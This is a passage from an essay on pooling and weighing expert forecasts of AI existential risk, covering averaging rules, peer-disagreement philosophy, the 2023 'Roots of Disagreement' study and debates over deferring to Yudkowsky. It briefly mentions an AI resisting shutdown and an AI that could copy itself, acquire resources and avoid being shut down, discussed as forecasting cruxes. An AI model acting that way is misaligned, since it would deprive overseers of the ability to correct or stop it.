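A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* found another case that favors the geometric mean. He simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence but each stop at a random time. Those who stop later have seen more and usually give more extreme estimates, so the geometric mean does better by giving extreme estimates more weight.

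Extremizing suits people who each hold separate evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, investigate independently, and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence that cuts the odds to a third of what they were. Someone with both pieces of evidence would cut the odds to a ninth and arrive at 10%. Any average of the two experts' estimates is 25%, but squaring the pooled odds gives 10%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, find the same shortfall with coins. Two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it 100 times, and one gets 70 heads while the other gets 30. If they pool their probabilities for each bias geometrically, the result is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200, so the pool has the right balance of heads and tails but reflects only half the evidence.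 Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove more generally that a weighted average of different forecasts doesn't behave as if it combines the forecasters' information, which is why they think it needs extremizing.

The right exponent depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share. If the five forecasters all started at 50% and had entirely separate evidence, the exponent would be 5, and the pooled probability would be less than two in a million. If they had the same evidence, it would be 1, which means no extremizing. Most people who estimate AI risk have read many of the same arguments, so their exponent should probably be close to 1.

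How to extremize also depends on the probability the forecasters started from. If the two experts had started at 10% instead of 50% and both moved up to 25%, each would have found evidence that triples the odds, and together they should go to 50%. Extremizing should therefore push the result away from the shared starting point, which needn't be 50%. Someone who thinks the five forecasters started at 1% should use the exponent of 1.5 to raise the pooled 6.5% to about 15%, not to lower it to 1.8%. Since there is no agreed starting probability for AI catastrophe, it isn't clear whether extremizing should raise or lower the pooled estimate.

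The 90% forecaster's odds are about 9,000 times those of the 0.1% forecaster. Random misreading of the same evidence could hardly produce such a gap. People that far apart usually have different views of how AI will develop and how governments and companies will respond, so the mean is the more natural choice. Its weakness is that it weights all five forecasters equally. Accepting 24.2% means giving the 90% forecaster a one-in-five chance of having the right view of the world, and there may be no good reason to choose one in five rather than one in fifty.

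### Merging outcomes and updating on news

The probability of an existential catastrophe should equal the probability of extinction plus that of a permanent loss of control that people survive. Suppose one forecaster gives 20% to extinction and 1% to a loss of control, and another gives 1% and 20%. Both put the total at 21%. The mean is 10.5% for each outcome, which adds up to 21%. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 4.8% for each, which adds up to only 9.6%.

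Pettigrew and Weisberg define geometric pooling over a complete list of outcomes and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This prevents the contradiction within any one list, but the result still depends on how the list divides the outcomes. The pooled chance of catastrophe is about 10% if the outcomes are "extinction", "loss of control" and "neither", but 21% if they are just "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". A survey that splits AI risk into several scenarios could therefore get a much lower geometric result than one that asks about them together.

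The geometric mean handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean, because it gives the same result whether forecasters pool before or after they update. Suppose two forecasters are at 1% and 25%, and news triples the odds for both. If they pool first, the geometric mean is 5.5%, which rises to 14.8% after the news. If they update first, they move to 2.9% and 50%, and the geometric mean is again 14.8%. The arithmetic mean gives 31% if they pool first and 26% if they update first. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the order also doesn't matter for the geometric mean when each person has updated on different evidence, provided they pool their probabilities for every possible course of events. They add that a person who reports all those probabilities has usually revealed her evidence anyway.

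Defenders of the mean can explain the discrepancy. The forecaster who said 25% thought the news more likely than the forecaster who said 1% did, so she should get more weight once it arrives. With these new weights, the mean of the updated estimates is also 31%.

The median gives the same answer whether you update before or after pooling, at least on a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters. But its answer can change depending on whether you merge outcomes before or after pooling. Extremizing fails both tests. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, news that triples everyone's odds multiplies the pooled odds by 5.2 instead of 3. *Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey of several pooling rules, evaluates them by the theoretical and practical goals they serve as well as by formal properties like these.

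Even the mean can mislead if it is taken over the wrong time period. In another of Ord's examples, two experts put the chance that an institution fails in any given year at 10% and 0.1%. The institution would last 10 years on average if the first is right and 1,000 years if the second is, so if each is equally likely to be right, its expected life is 505 years. Averaging the annual probabilities first gives 5.05% and an expected life of just under 20 years. This is too low because it ignores that each year the institution survives is evidence for the second expert. Anyone pooling annual estimates of AI risk should likewise first convert each person's estimate to the period of interest.

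### Evidence from questions with known answers

Which rule works best is partly an empirical matter. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared rules in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median, and extremizing improved it further. But they chose the best exponent for extremizing after seeing the outcomes, so it might not do as well on new questions.

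A larger test used 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had an average log score of 0.370 (lower is better), compared with 0.380 for the median and 0.392 for the mean. With equal weights, the geometric mean was still the best of the three, but its score of 0.409 was worse than all three weighted scores.

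How well extremizing worked depended on the exponent. An exponent of 2.5 worsened the geometric mean's score to 0.386. Sevilla later tried about 1.5 on a slightly larger set of questions and got 0.350. He improved this to 0.340 by extremizing away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved yes, but nobody could have known that share in advance. Metaculus forecasters were too cautious before 2020 and have since become better calibrated, so an exponent fitted to old questions could extremize too much on new ones.

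These results are a good reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds for ordinary forecasting, but much weaker evidence for using it to estimate extinction risk. More than a third of the Metaculus questions resolved yes, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Such questions can't show whether someone who gives 0.0001% for an unprecedented event deserves more influence than someone who gives 0.1%.

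### Froolow's 19% and 1.6%

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow argued that people had greatly overestimated AI risk because they handled uncertainty badly. Froolow used a model by Joseph Carlsmith that splits the path to catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen. For example, it has to be hard to make advanced AI systems safe, and systems that seek power have to gain enough to disempower humanity. Froolow asked 42 readers of websites that often discuss AI risk for the probability of each step.

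Froolow first pooled the answers to each step and multiplied the six results, which gave 18.7%. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six. Pooling these forecasts gave 1.6%. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds and differ only in the stage at which Froolow pooled. The 9.65% in this table is also from Froolow's essay, and the other three figures come from later exchanges with readers.

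| What Froolow pooled | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each step, before multiplying | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Each respondent's own product of six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| 5,000 products of randomly mixed answers | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The geometric mean gives the higher figure in the first row because the answers to a single step averaged about two-thirds, and above 50% it tends to pull toward 100%. Most of the products are small, so for them the geometric mean pulls toward zero. The mean gives nearly the same result in the first and third rows because the mixtures treat the steps as independent.

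Real respondents who gave a high probability to one step tended to give high probabilities to others, so multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging the results across all respondents gave 17.3%. Suppose one person gives 10% to all six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random assumes that each is right about some of the steps, and nearly always gives a small number. If one of them understands AI better than the other, the mixtures are misleading.

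A reader also found a problem with treating 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. In 7.6% of the mixtures, the risk was above 35%. If each mixture is a way the world might be, those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. On that interpretation, the right figure is the arithmetic mean, 9.65%. Froolow leaned slightly toward the geometric mean but cared more about the spread, because the risk was below 3% in about half of the mixtures and at least 50% in about 5% of them. That spread might matter to someone planning for both kinds of world, whichever average she uses.

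### Whether to drop outliers

Real surveys contain much more extreme estimates than the five above. In the 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty.

An answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, whatever the other answers are. An analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on which number she chooses. In the five-person example, replacing a zero with 0.1% gives 6.5%, while using 0.0001% gives 1.7%.

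Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, ran into this problem when he reanalyzed forecasts of when AI could do all human work. For nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves were practically 0 or 1, so he couldn't use the geometric mean of odds directly. He tried winsorizing, which means replacing values beyond some limit with the limit itself. The ordinary mean matched the geometric mean of odds when the limits were roughly 10% and 90%. He considers those limits extreme, since respondents were asked for dates at 10% and 90% probability. Because the choice of limits is subjective and has such a large effect, he rejected winsorizing for headline results and used the median, though he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

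The best reason to drop outliers is that some aren't serious estimates. People mistype, misread questions or answer without thinking, and forecasters have joked about betting low on extinction because nobody will be around to score them if it happens. A few such answers can dominate a geometric mean. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the result rose from 1.6% to around 7%.

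But dropping the same number of estimates from each end can still move the mean a long way in one direction. In the five-person example it cuts the mean from 24.2% to 10.3%, almost entirely because it removes the 90% estimate. It also assumes that the person who disagrees most with everyone else has nothing to contribute, though she may know something they don't.

Two examples from the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* show how hard it is to tell from the numbers alone whether to drop an outlying estimate. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, and it would be foolish to buy tickets on the strength of it. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine of them calculate how likely a sequence of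 that length is to occur by chance and say about 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, but the tenth person is badly wrong about the lottery and probably right about the virus. To decide whether to drop the tenth estimate, we have to ask that person how they arrived at it.

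## The case for judging the arguments yourself

The nine people who put the chance of catching the virus at 1 in 100 million should switch to 1 in 10 once they hear that the tenth has looked up the sequence. They shouldn't average their estimates with hers, because she has a better reason. On this view, an estimate should depend on the reasons for it, not on how many people hold it.

The virus case is easy because the nine were missing a fact. But people who disagree about AI risk have often read the same arguments and differ on how strong they are.

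### Kelly's total evidence view

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two peers, here called Ruth and Sam, who have studied the same evidence. Ruth's credence in some hypothesis is 20% and Sam's is 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. But suppose the evidence supports 20%, and Ruth is at 20% because she saw that, while Sam misjudged the evidence. Kelly finds it implausible that Ruth should move as far as Sam.

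Kelly objects that the evidence stops mattering as soon as the two compare notes, because their credences alone determine the answer. In another of his examples, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers both misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They average their credences and settle on 80%. According to the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable credence for them, and it would be unreasonable to be any less confident. Kelly doubts that averaging two mistaken credences is enough to produce a rational one.

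Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, on which Ruth's belief should depend on all her evidence. That now includes both the original evidence and the fact that she got 20% from it while Sam got 80%. Opinions count as evidence too. A forecast of rain is evidence of rain because the two tend to go together, just as red litmus paper and acid do. But Kelly sees no justification for giving opinions all the weight and everything else none. Ruth's and Sam's opinions roughly cancel out, while the original evidence still favors a low credence, so both should end up somewhere between 20% and 50%.

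Other people's opinions can still matter a great deal on this view. Kelly describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone in her study. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently judges it unsound. The proof is correct, but she should still become less confident, because she can't be certain that the mistake isn't hers. As more independent peers weigh in, their opinions make up more of her total evidence. With enough of them, the original evidence hardly counts, and the total evidence view leads to nearly the same conclusion as the equal weight view.

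A valid proof is about the strongest evidence anyone can have, and nobody has anything close to a proof that AI will or won't take over. A safety researcher who puts the chance of takeover at 90% therefore has much weaker grounds than the mathematician for keeping that estimate when 99 peers disagree, provided the peers reached their estimates independently.

The obvious objection is that Sam also thinks he read the evidence correctly. Kelly answers that good and bad reasoning can feel the same without being equally justified. That is true, but it doesn't help Ruth and Sam find out which of them reasoned well. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but still maintains that equal weight, or something close to it, has to be correct. *More hope for conciliationism* describes the difficulty. If Ruth changes her estimate, she seems to ignore the evidence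 that supported 20%, and if she doesn't, she seems to ignore evidence that she made a mistake.

### Screening off

Kelly's view leaves open how much an expert's opinion adds for someone who already knows the expert's reasons. Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that it adds very little, and nothing in the ideal case.

One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, learning the second doesn't change your credence. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it is on there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9%. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it. Night makes the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler, so the sprinkler screens off the night.

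Yudkowsky puts truth, argument and authority in a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. Someone who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that good arguments probably exist, and so that the claim is probably true. Someone who already knows the arguments gains nothing from the expert's belief:

P(claim | arguments, expert's belief) = P(claim | arguments)

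He illustrates this with a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each say something surprising about rocks. At first, a listener will believe the geologist far more readily. But if both then make equally good technical cases, and their references check out, the geologist loses nearly all of that advantage.

A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that rearranging a few words would show just as well that authority screens off argument. The objection fails in principle, because the expert's belief is connected to the truth only through the arguments. But the commenter's version does apply to people who can't follow the arguments. A patient who can't read an X-ray, for example, learns almost everything from the radiologist's verdict. Yudkowsky's own examples assume a listener who understands all the technical points.

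The ideal case also requires the listener to know everything the expert's view rests on. Experts are more likely to have heard of any counterevidence, and they may judge a step in an argument by intuitions that took thirty years to develop. For these reasons, Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can eliminate authority completely. He would trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself, though he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

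He could find that error because anyone can check algebra line by line. Estimates of AI risk are much harder to check. Christiano's estimates probably depend partly on what he learned from years of training AI systems, which he can't fully convey in a lecture. A reader who has studied all his published arguments knows only part of the basis for his estimates, so she should still give them some weight.

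### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky later attacked modesty as a general policy. He thinks people should spend most of their time on the subject and much less on asking who is reliable. When they compare their reliability with other people's, they should use everything they know about both. If someone has practiced avoiding a particular bias and has seen her judgment improve, she should count that. He says advocates of modesty would have her consider only something very general, such as her belief that she reasons better than average, which every crank shares.

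He argues that this rule has absurd consequences. Many people who are dreaming believe that they are awake. If people are awake in only two-thirds of the moments when they believe they are, the rule implies that you should be only 67% confident that you are awake now. Under the same rule, a superintelligent AI would have to conclude that it was probably a patient in a psychiatric hospital, because so far everyone who believed they were vastly more intelligent than humans has been wrong. The AI has plenty of specific evidence that it isn't a patient, and it should use that evidence even though a patient might claim to have the same.

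These examples work against anyone who refuses to look at the details, but Lewis lets people consider expertise and bias when deciding whose opinion to trust. Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God when most of humanity does, and Lewis has partly accepted that consequence with his 10%.

Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once wanted to teach volunteers to abandon failing projects, and thought the best way was to write a detailed script for the class. His colleague Anna Salamon heard and understood his reasons, but still thought they should improvise a class and see what happened. He spent a couple of months on the script, and it failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her, especially after she has heard him out. He points out that the usual rules for modesty wouldn't have helped, because neither of them was in a majority and outsiders would have thought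 he had the better record as a teacher.

One reader replied that a modest person would have trusted neither of them and asked an experienced teacher instead. That seems right about teaching, but nobody has experience of human extinction.

Yudkowsky says he would take modesty much more seriously if he saw modest people outperform him, and the same test applies to his own forecasts.

### Marking the steps that rest on trust

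Almost nobody who judges the arguments about AI for herself checks every step. Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, suggests a way to keep track of the unchecked steps, which he takes from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician using Lean can type "sorry" in place of a step she hasn't proved yet, and the program treats that step as proved so that she can see whether the rest of the proof works. Shlegeris wants people to write out their arguments about AI in the same way, marking each step they are taking on trust. They can still believe the conclusion, but they will know what kind of news should change their minds.

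Suppose a student thinks four things must happen for AI to take over, and gives them probabilities of 80%, 50%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives 10%. She got the third figure from a security researcher and has marked it "sorry". If he later lowers it to 10%, she knows that her estimate should fall to 2%. If she had remembered only the final 10%, she wouldn't know that his change of mind affected it.

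Shlegeris learned this from his own experience. A very short argument first convinced him that AI safety research was useful: superintelligence would be a big deal, and it wasn't clear what goal to give it. He later noticed three objections that the argument didn't answer. AI might gain power gradually, some other technology might transform the world first, or useful safety work might be impossible until people knew how advanced AI would be built. He believes all three have good answers, but he didn't have them when he was convinced.

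Another safety researcher, who worked at Anthropic, doubts that forming your own view is a good way to get accurate beliefs. The researcher finds it fairly easy to identify people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and to average several of their opinions. In the researcher's experience, having your own view is more valuable for motivation and for the many small decisions that research requires. These are good reasons to study the arguments, but not to trust your own estimate over other people's.

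### How reliably people judge arguments

Screening off works only if the reader knows how good an argument is, and she has only her impression of its quality. That impression depends partly on things other than the quality itself. Clear, confident writing or a famous author can make a weak argument look strong. A reader may also be less critical of an argument for something she already believes.

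Prior beliefs can even affect how people interpret evidence. Suppose a news report says that an AI system has resisted being shut down. A reader who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system defying a powerful government, while one who doesn't may picture a harmless glitch that only technically counts as resistance. The two could disagree more after reading the report than they did before.

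People may also want an argument to be right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a study on AI risk noted that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history. People who build AI have a comparable motive to find those researchers' arguments weak.

The real quality of an argument therefore separately affects the experts' belief and the reader's impression. Each has its own errors, so each gives information the other lacks, and the reader should use both. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are a convenient scale for combining them. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 27% about −1, and 4.7% about −3.

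Suppose you study the arguments and arrive at −1, and you think that readings like yours have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The experts' combined reading is −3, with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, neither reading is biased, and you have nothing else to go on, you should weight each reading by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Your weight is 1/4 and theirs is 1:

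(1/4 × (−1) + 1 × (−3)) / (1/4 + 1) = −3.25 / 1.25 = −2.6

Converted back to a probability, −2.6 is about 7%. Studying the arguments has raised your estimate from the experts' 4.7%, but it is still far below your own 27%. The result depends heavily on how reliable you think you are.

| Standard deviation of your reading | Combined log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | −1.4 | 20% |
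| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 4 | −2.9 | 5% |

A standard deviation of 0 means that you know exactly how strong the arguments are, so the experts' opinion adds nothing, which is called screening off. With a standard deviation of 1, your reading is as reliable as the experts' combined reading, and you should give the two equal weight.

The December 2024 survey gives a rough idea of how large a reader's error might be. Its quartiles of 1% and 25% are 3.5 apart in log-odds, which would mean a standard deviation of about 2.6 if the answers followed a bell curve. A reader who judges the arguments no better than a typical AI researcher should probably assume an error at least that large, unless much of the spread came from people interpreting the question differently.

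Independence matters as well. You may have read the same essays as the experts and made some of the same mistakes. If your errors have a standard deviation of 2 and theirs have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.5 between them would be enough to reduce the best weight for your own reading to zero.

### The "Roots of Disagreement" study

If the arguments about AI risk were easy to judge, discussing them thoroughly should bring people closer to agreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly, and published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

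The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organizers expected all of them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of them.

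The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out a world in which many people survive under the permanent control of AI.

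The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Both groups then debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most of the skeptics attended three sessions where they could question specialists on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

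| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Even that small change wasn't mainly due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited how governments or the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and AI risk was getting much more attention. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typing error.

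Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding was the main problem, because each group could summarize the other's best arguments well. But a commenter on the summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned side left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own list began with the opposite claim, that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The omission may have been important, because people who start from one of these claims will probably reach a very different estimate from people who start from the other.

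### The cruxes

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on 33 of them, most of which would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said that such a finding would make them more worried, because they trusted demonstrations more than theory. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without such a finding.

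But on average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%. No single question could be expected to move the skeptics by many percentage points.

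The two groups were also unsure about different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. An answer that mattered a lot to one group would often have mattered little to the other. Economic growth and most measures of AI ability were weak cruxes. One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would suggest surprising new evidence, though it could also reflect a wish to agree with friends.

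The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

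Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, and it reflected different ways of thinking about the future. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and feared that humanity would fare no better against a more intelligent rival.

### A participant's complaint

One participant has complained that people routinely misinterpret the study when they cite 0.12% as the superforecasters' p(doom), because the question was about literal extinction and p(doom) often includes futures in which people survive but lose control. The participant gives 20 to 30% for doom in that broader sense and less than 5% for extinction. Many of the skeptics also thought AI would be enormously important, and the participant guesses that their estimates would be higher now that AI is far more advanced than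 GPT-4.

The complaint is mostly right. The question covered a lasting collapse as well as extinction, but it left out most of what some people fear. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the question captured only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. 0.12% also can't be the typical superforecaster's estimate, because the organizers chose the skeptics for their low estimates.

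Still, the definition doesn't explain most of the gap. The organizers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

### Whether failing to persuade counts against an argument

A superforecaster who commented on the summary thought the result was bad news for the concerned side. The superforecaster argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which fails to convince careful people with no particular bias after many hours probably isn't an exception. A participant in the study answered that these people weren't neutral, since the organizers had chosen them for their skepticism. The superforecaster replied that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament hadn't been chosen for skepticism, and the arguments hadn't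 moved them much either.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why selection matters. Suppose a sound argument convinces a careful, neutral reader 60% of the time, and an unsound one does so 20% of the time. If the reader isn't convinced, the odds that the argument is sound fall by half, because sound arguments fail to convince her 40% of the time and unsound ones 80%. Now suppose she has already heard the argument once and wasn't convinced, so the chance of convincing her is only 15% if it is sound and 5% if it isn't. If she still isn't convinced, the odds fall by only about a tenth. The 11 skeptics also read the same material and talked to each other, so they don't count as 11 separate tests.

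The skeptics' arguments also failed to persuade the concerned group, which the organizers had chosen for its high estimates. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either side's arguments. It gives anyone who studies the question alone a much better reason to assume a large error in her own reading, since people who had spent weeks on the arguments still ended up with odds that differed 200-fold.

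By 2030 most of the study's questions will have answers, and people will be able to see which group predicted AI progress more accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's accuracy on these questions should increase trust in that group's estimate for 2100.

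## The case for trusting particular people, and what track records show

Most people who want an opinion on AI risk can't spend 80 hours on it, the time the median skeptic spent in the 2023 study. Many couldn't tell a good technical argument from a bad one even if they did. But they may still be able to tell who is likely to be right, just as a patient who knows no medicine can often find a good surgeon. A few people have thought about AI risk for decades, and someone who defers to them gets the benefit of that work without repeating it.

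Trusting only a few people makes sense only if they are much better judges than everyone else and an outsider can tell who they are. Suppose ten people estimate the risk. Nine make errors with a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, while the tenth, Priya, has a standard deviation of 1. If all the errors are independent, the plain average of the ten has a standard deviation of 0.9, so it is slightly more reliable than Priya alone. A reader who meant to trust the best judge but picked somebody else by mistake would do far worse. The best weighting gives Priya half the weight and divides the rest equally among the other nine, which brings the standard deviation down to 0.7. The case for trusting her alone is much stronger if the other nine all learned the subject from the same book and share its mistakes exactly, because the average of the ten would then have a standard deviation of 2.7.

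### How to pick someone

The easiest thing to check is how long a person has thought about the question. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that if he had ten hours to form a view on some use of nanotechnology, he wouldn't spend them learning the chemistry while ignoring people who had already thought about the question. But time helps most when people soon find out whether they were right, and people who forecast human extinction don't get the quick feedback that weather forecasters do.

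Being the first to see a problem is another possible sign of good judgment, since it means noticing something that others missed. Garfinkel would give pioneers some extra deference, other things being equal. But they may be attached to their theory, and some were early only because they needed less evidence than others did. He doubts, for example, that the first person to take the COVID-19 lab-leak theory seriously is now the best judge of whether it is true. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example is Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed AI risk and later wrote an analysis of why he had done so.

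Forecasters usually care about calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Measures of accuracy such as the log score also depend on how well she can tell the wet days from the dry ones.

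Forecasting accuracy persists, at least on short-range questions. The original superforecasters were the top 2% of the volunteers in a large forecasting project, and AI Impacts reports that about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next. If luck alone had determined the ranking, only about 2% would have kept it.

Few AI safety researchers have a record of this kind. Anyone assessing the others has to work from scattered public claims, often vague and made years apart. In 2022 Garfinkel tried to do this for Yudkowsky, and the argument that followed illustrates the difficulties.

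### Garfinkel's examples

Yudkowsky had begun writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel put the risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He suspected that some people, especially newcomers, were more frightened than they needed to be because they deferred too much to a few famous figures. He argued that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other smart person who had spent a lot of time on AI risk.

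He regards two of his examples as fairly clear failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to end in human extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was also designing a new programming language for the job, Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

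The other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon transform the world without much computing power. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more, and both have since been central to AI progress. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated his early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive when they still had large gaps, but Yudkowsky recalls that his credence in doom was around 50% at the time. Yudkowsky later relied on coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. These start from a theorem that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if maximizing some quantity. Garfinkel thinks critics have shown that little or nothing follows from the theorem about real AI systems. Finally, he complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly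 taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. The selection makes the list hard to use, because a critic who looked only for failures would find the same six whether there had been eight bold predictions, which would be a terrible record, or sixty, which would be an excellent one.

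### The replies

A commenter pointed out that both clear failures come from the start of Yudkowsky's career, when he was around 20. Someone else compared the nanotechnology prediction to a foolish high school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age decide that a new technology is about to kill everyone, help found an organization to prevent it and devote years to the work. He also noted that the prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI. The resemblance is a good reason to count the prediction, but it is only one prediction, made 23 years earlier.

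The later examples have a different problem. To decide whether Yudkowsky overrated his arguments in 2010, a reader has to judge those arguments, and a reader who could do that would have much less need to defer to anyone. The same difficulty came up in discussion of his views on physics. Yudkowsky has insisted that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, is obviously correct. One commenter counted this against him, arguing that many-worlds might well be right but nobody could reasonably be so sure. A former professional physicist who shares Yudkowsky's view counted it in his favor, arguing that being confidently right deserves more credit than being hesitantly right. Physicists still disagree about many-worlds, so people also disagree about whether this part of his record is good or bad.

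Ngo objected to the whole method. He considers Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argues that other researchers have cleaner records mostly because they lacked the early insights and so never made any big claims. In his view, a mixed record comes with working on something new. He thinks people should defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's.

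He also noticed that public records favor people who report their all-things-considered credences. Suppose two researchers both have an independent impression that the chance of catastrophe is 99%. One reports that number, while the other reports 60% out of respect for her colleagues' views. If no catastrophe happens, she will look like a much better forecaster, though her own analysis was just as wrong as his. Readers who defer to her are partly deferring to the people she deferred to.

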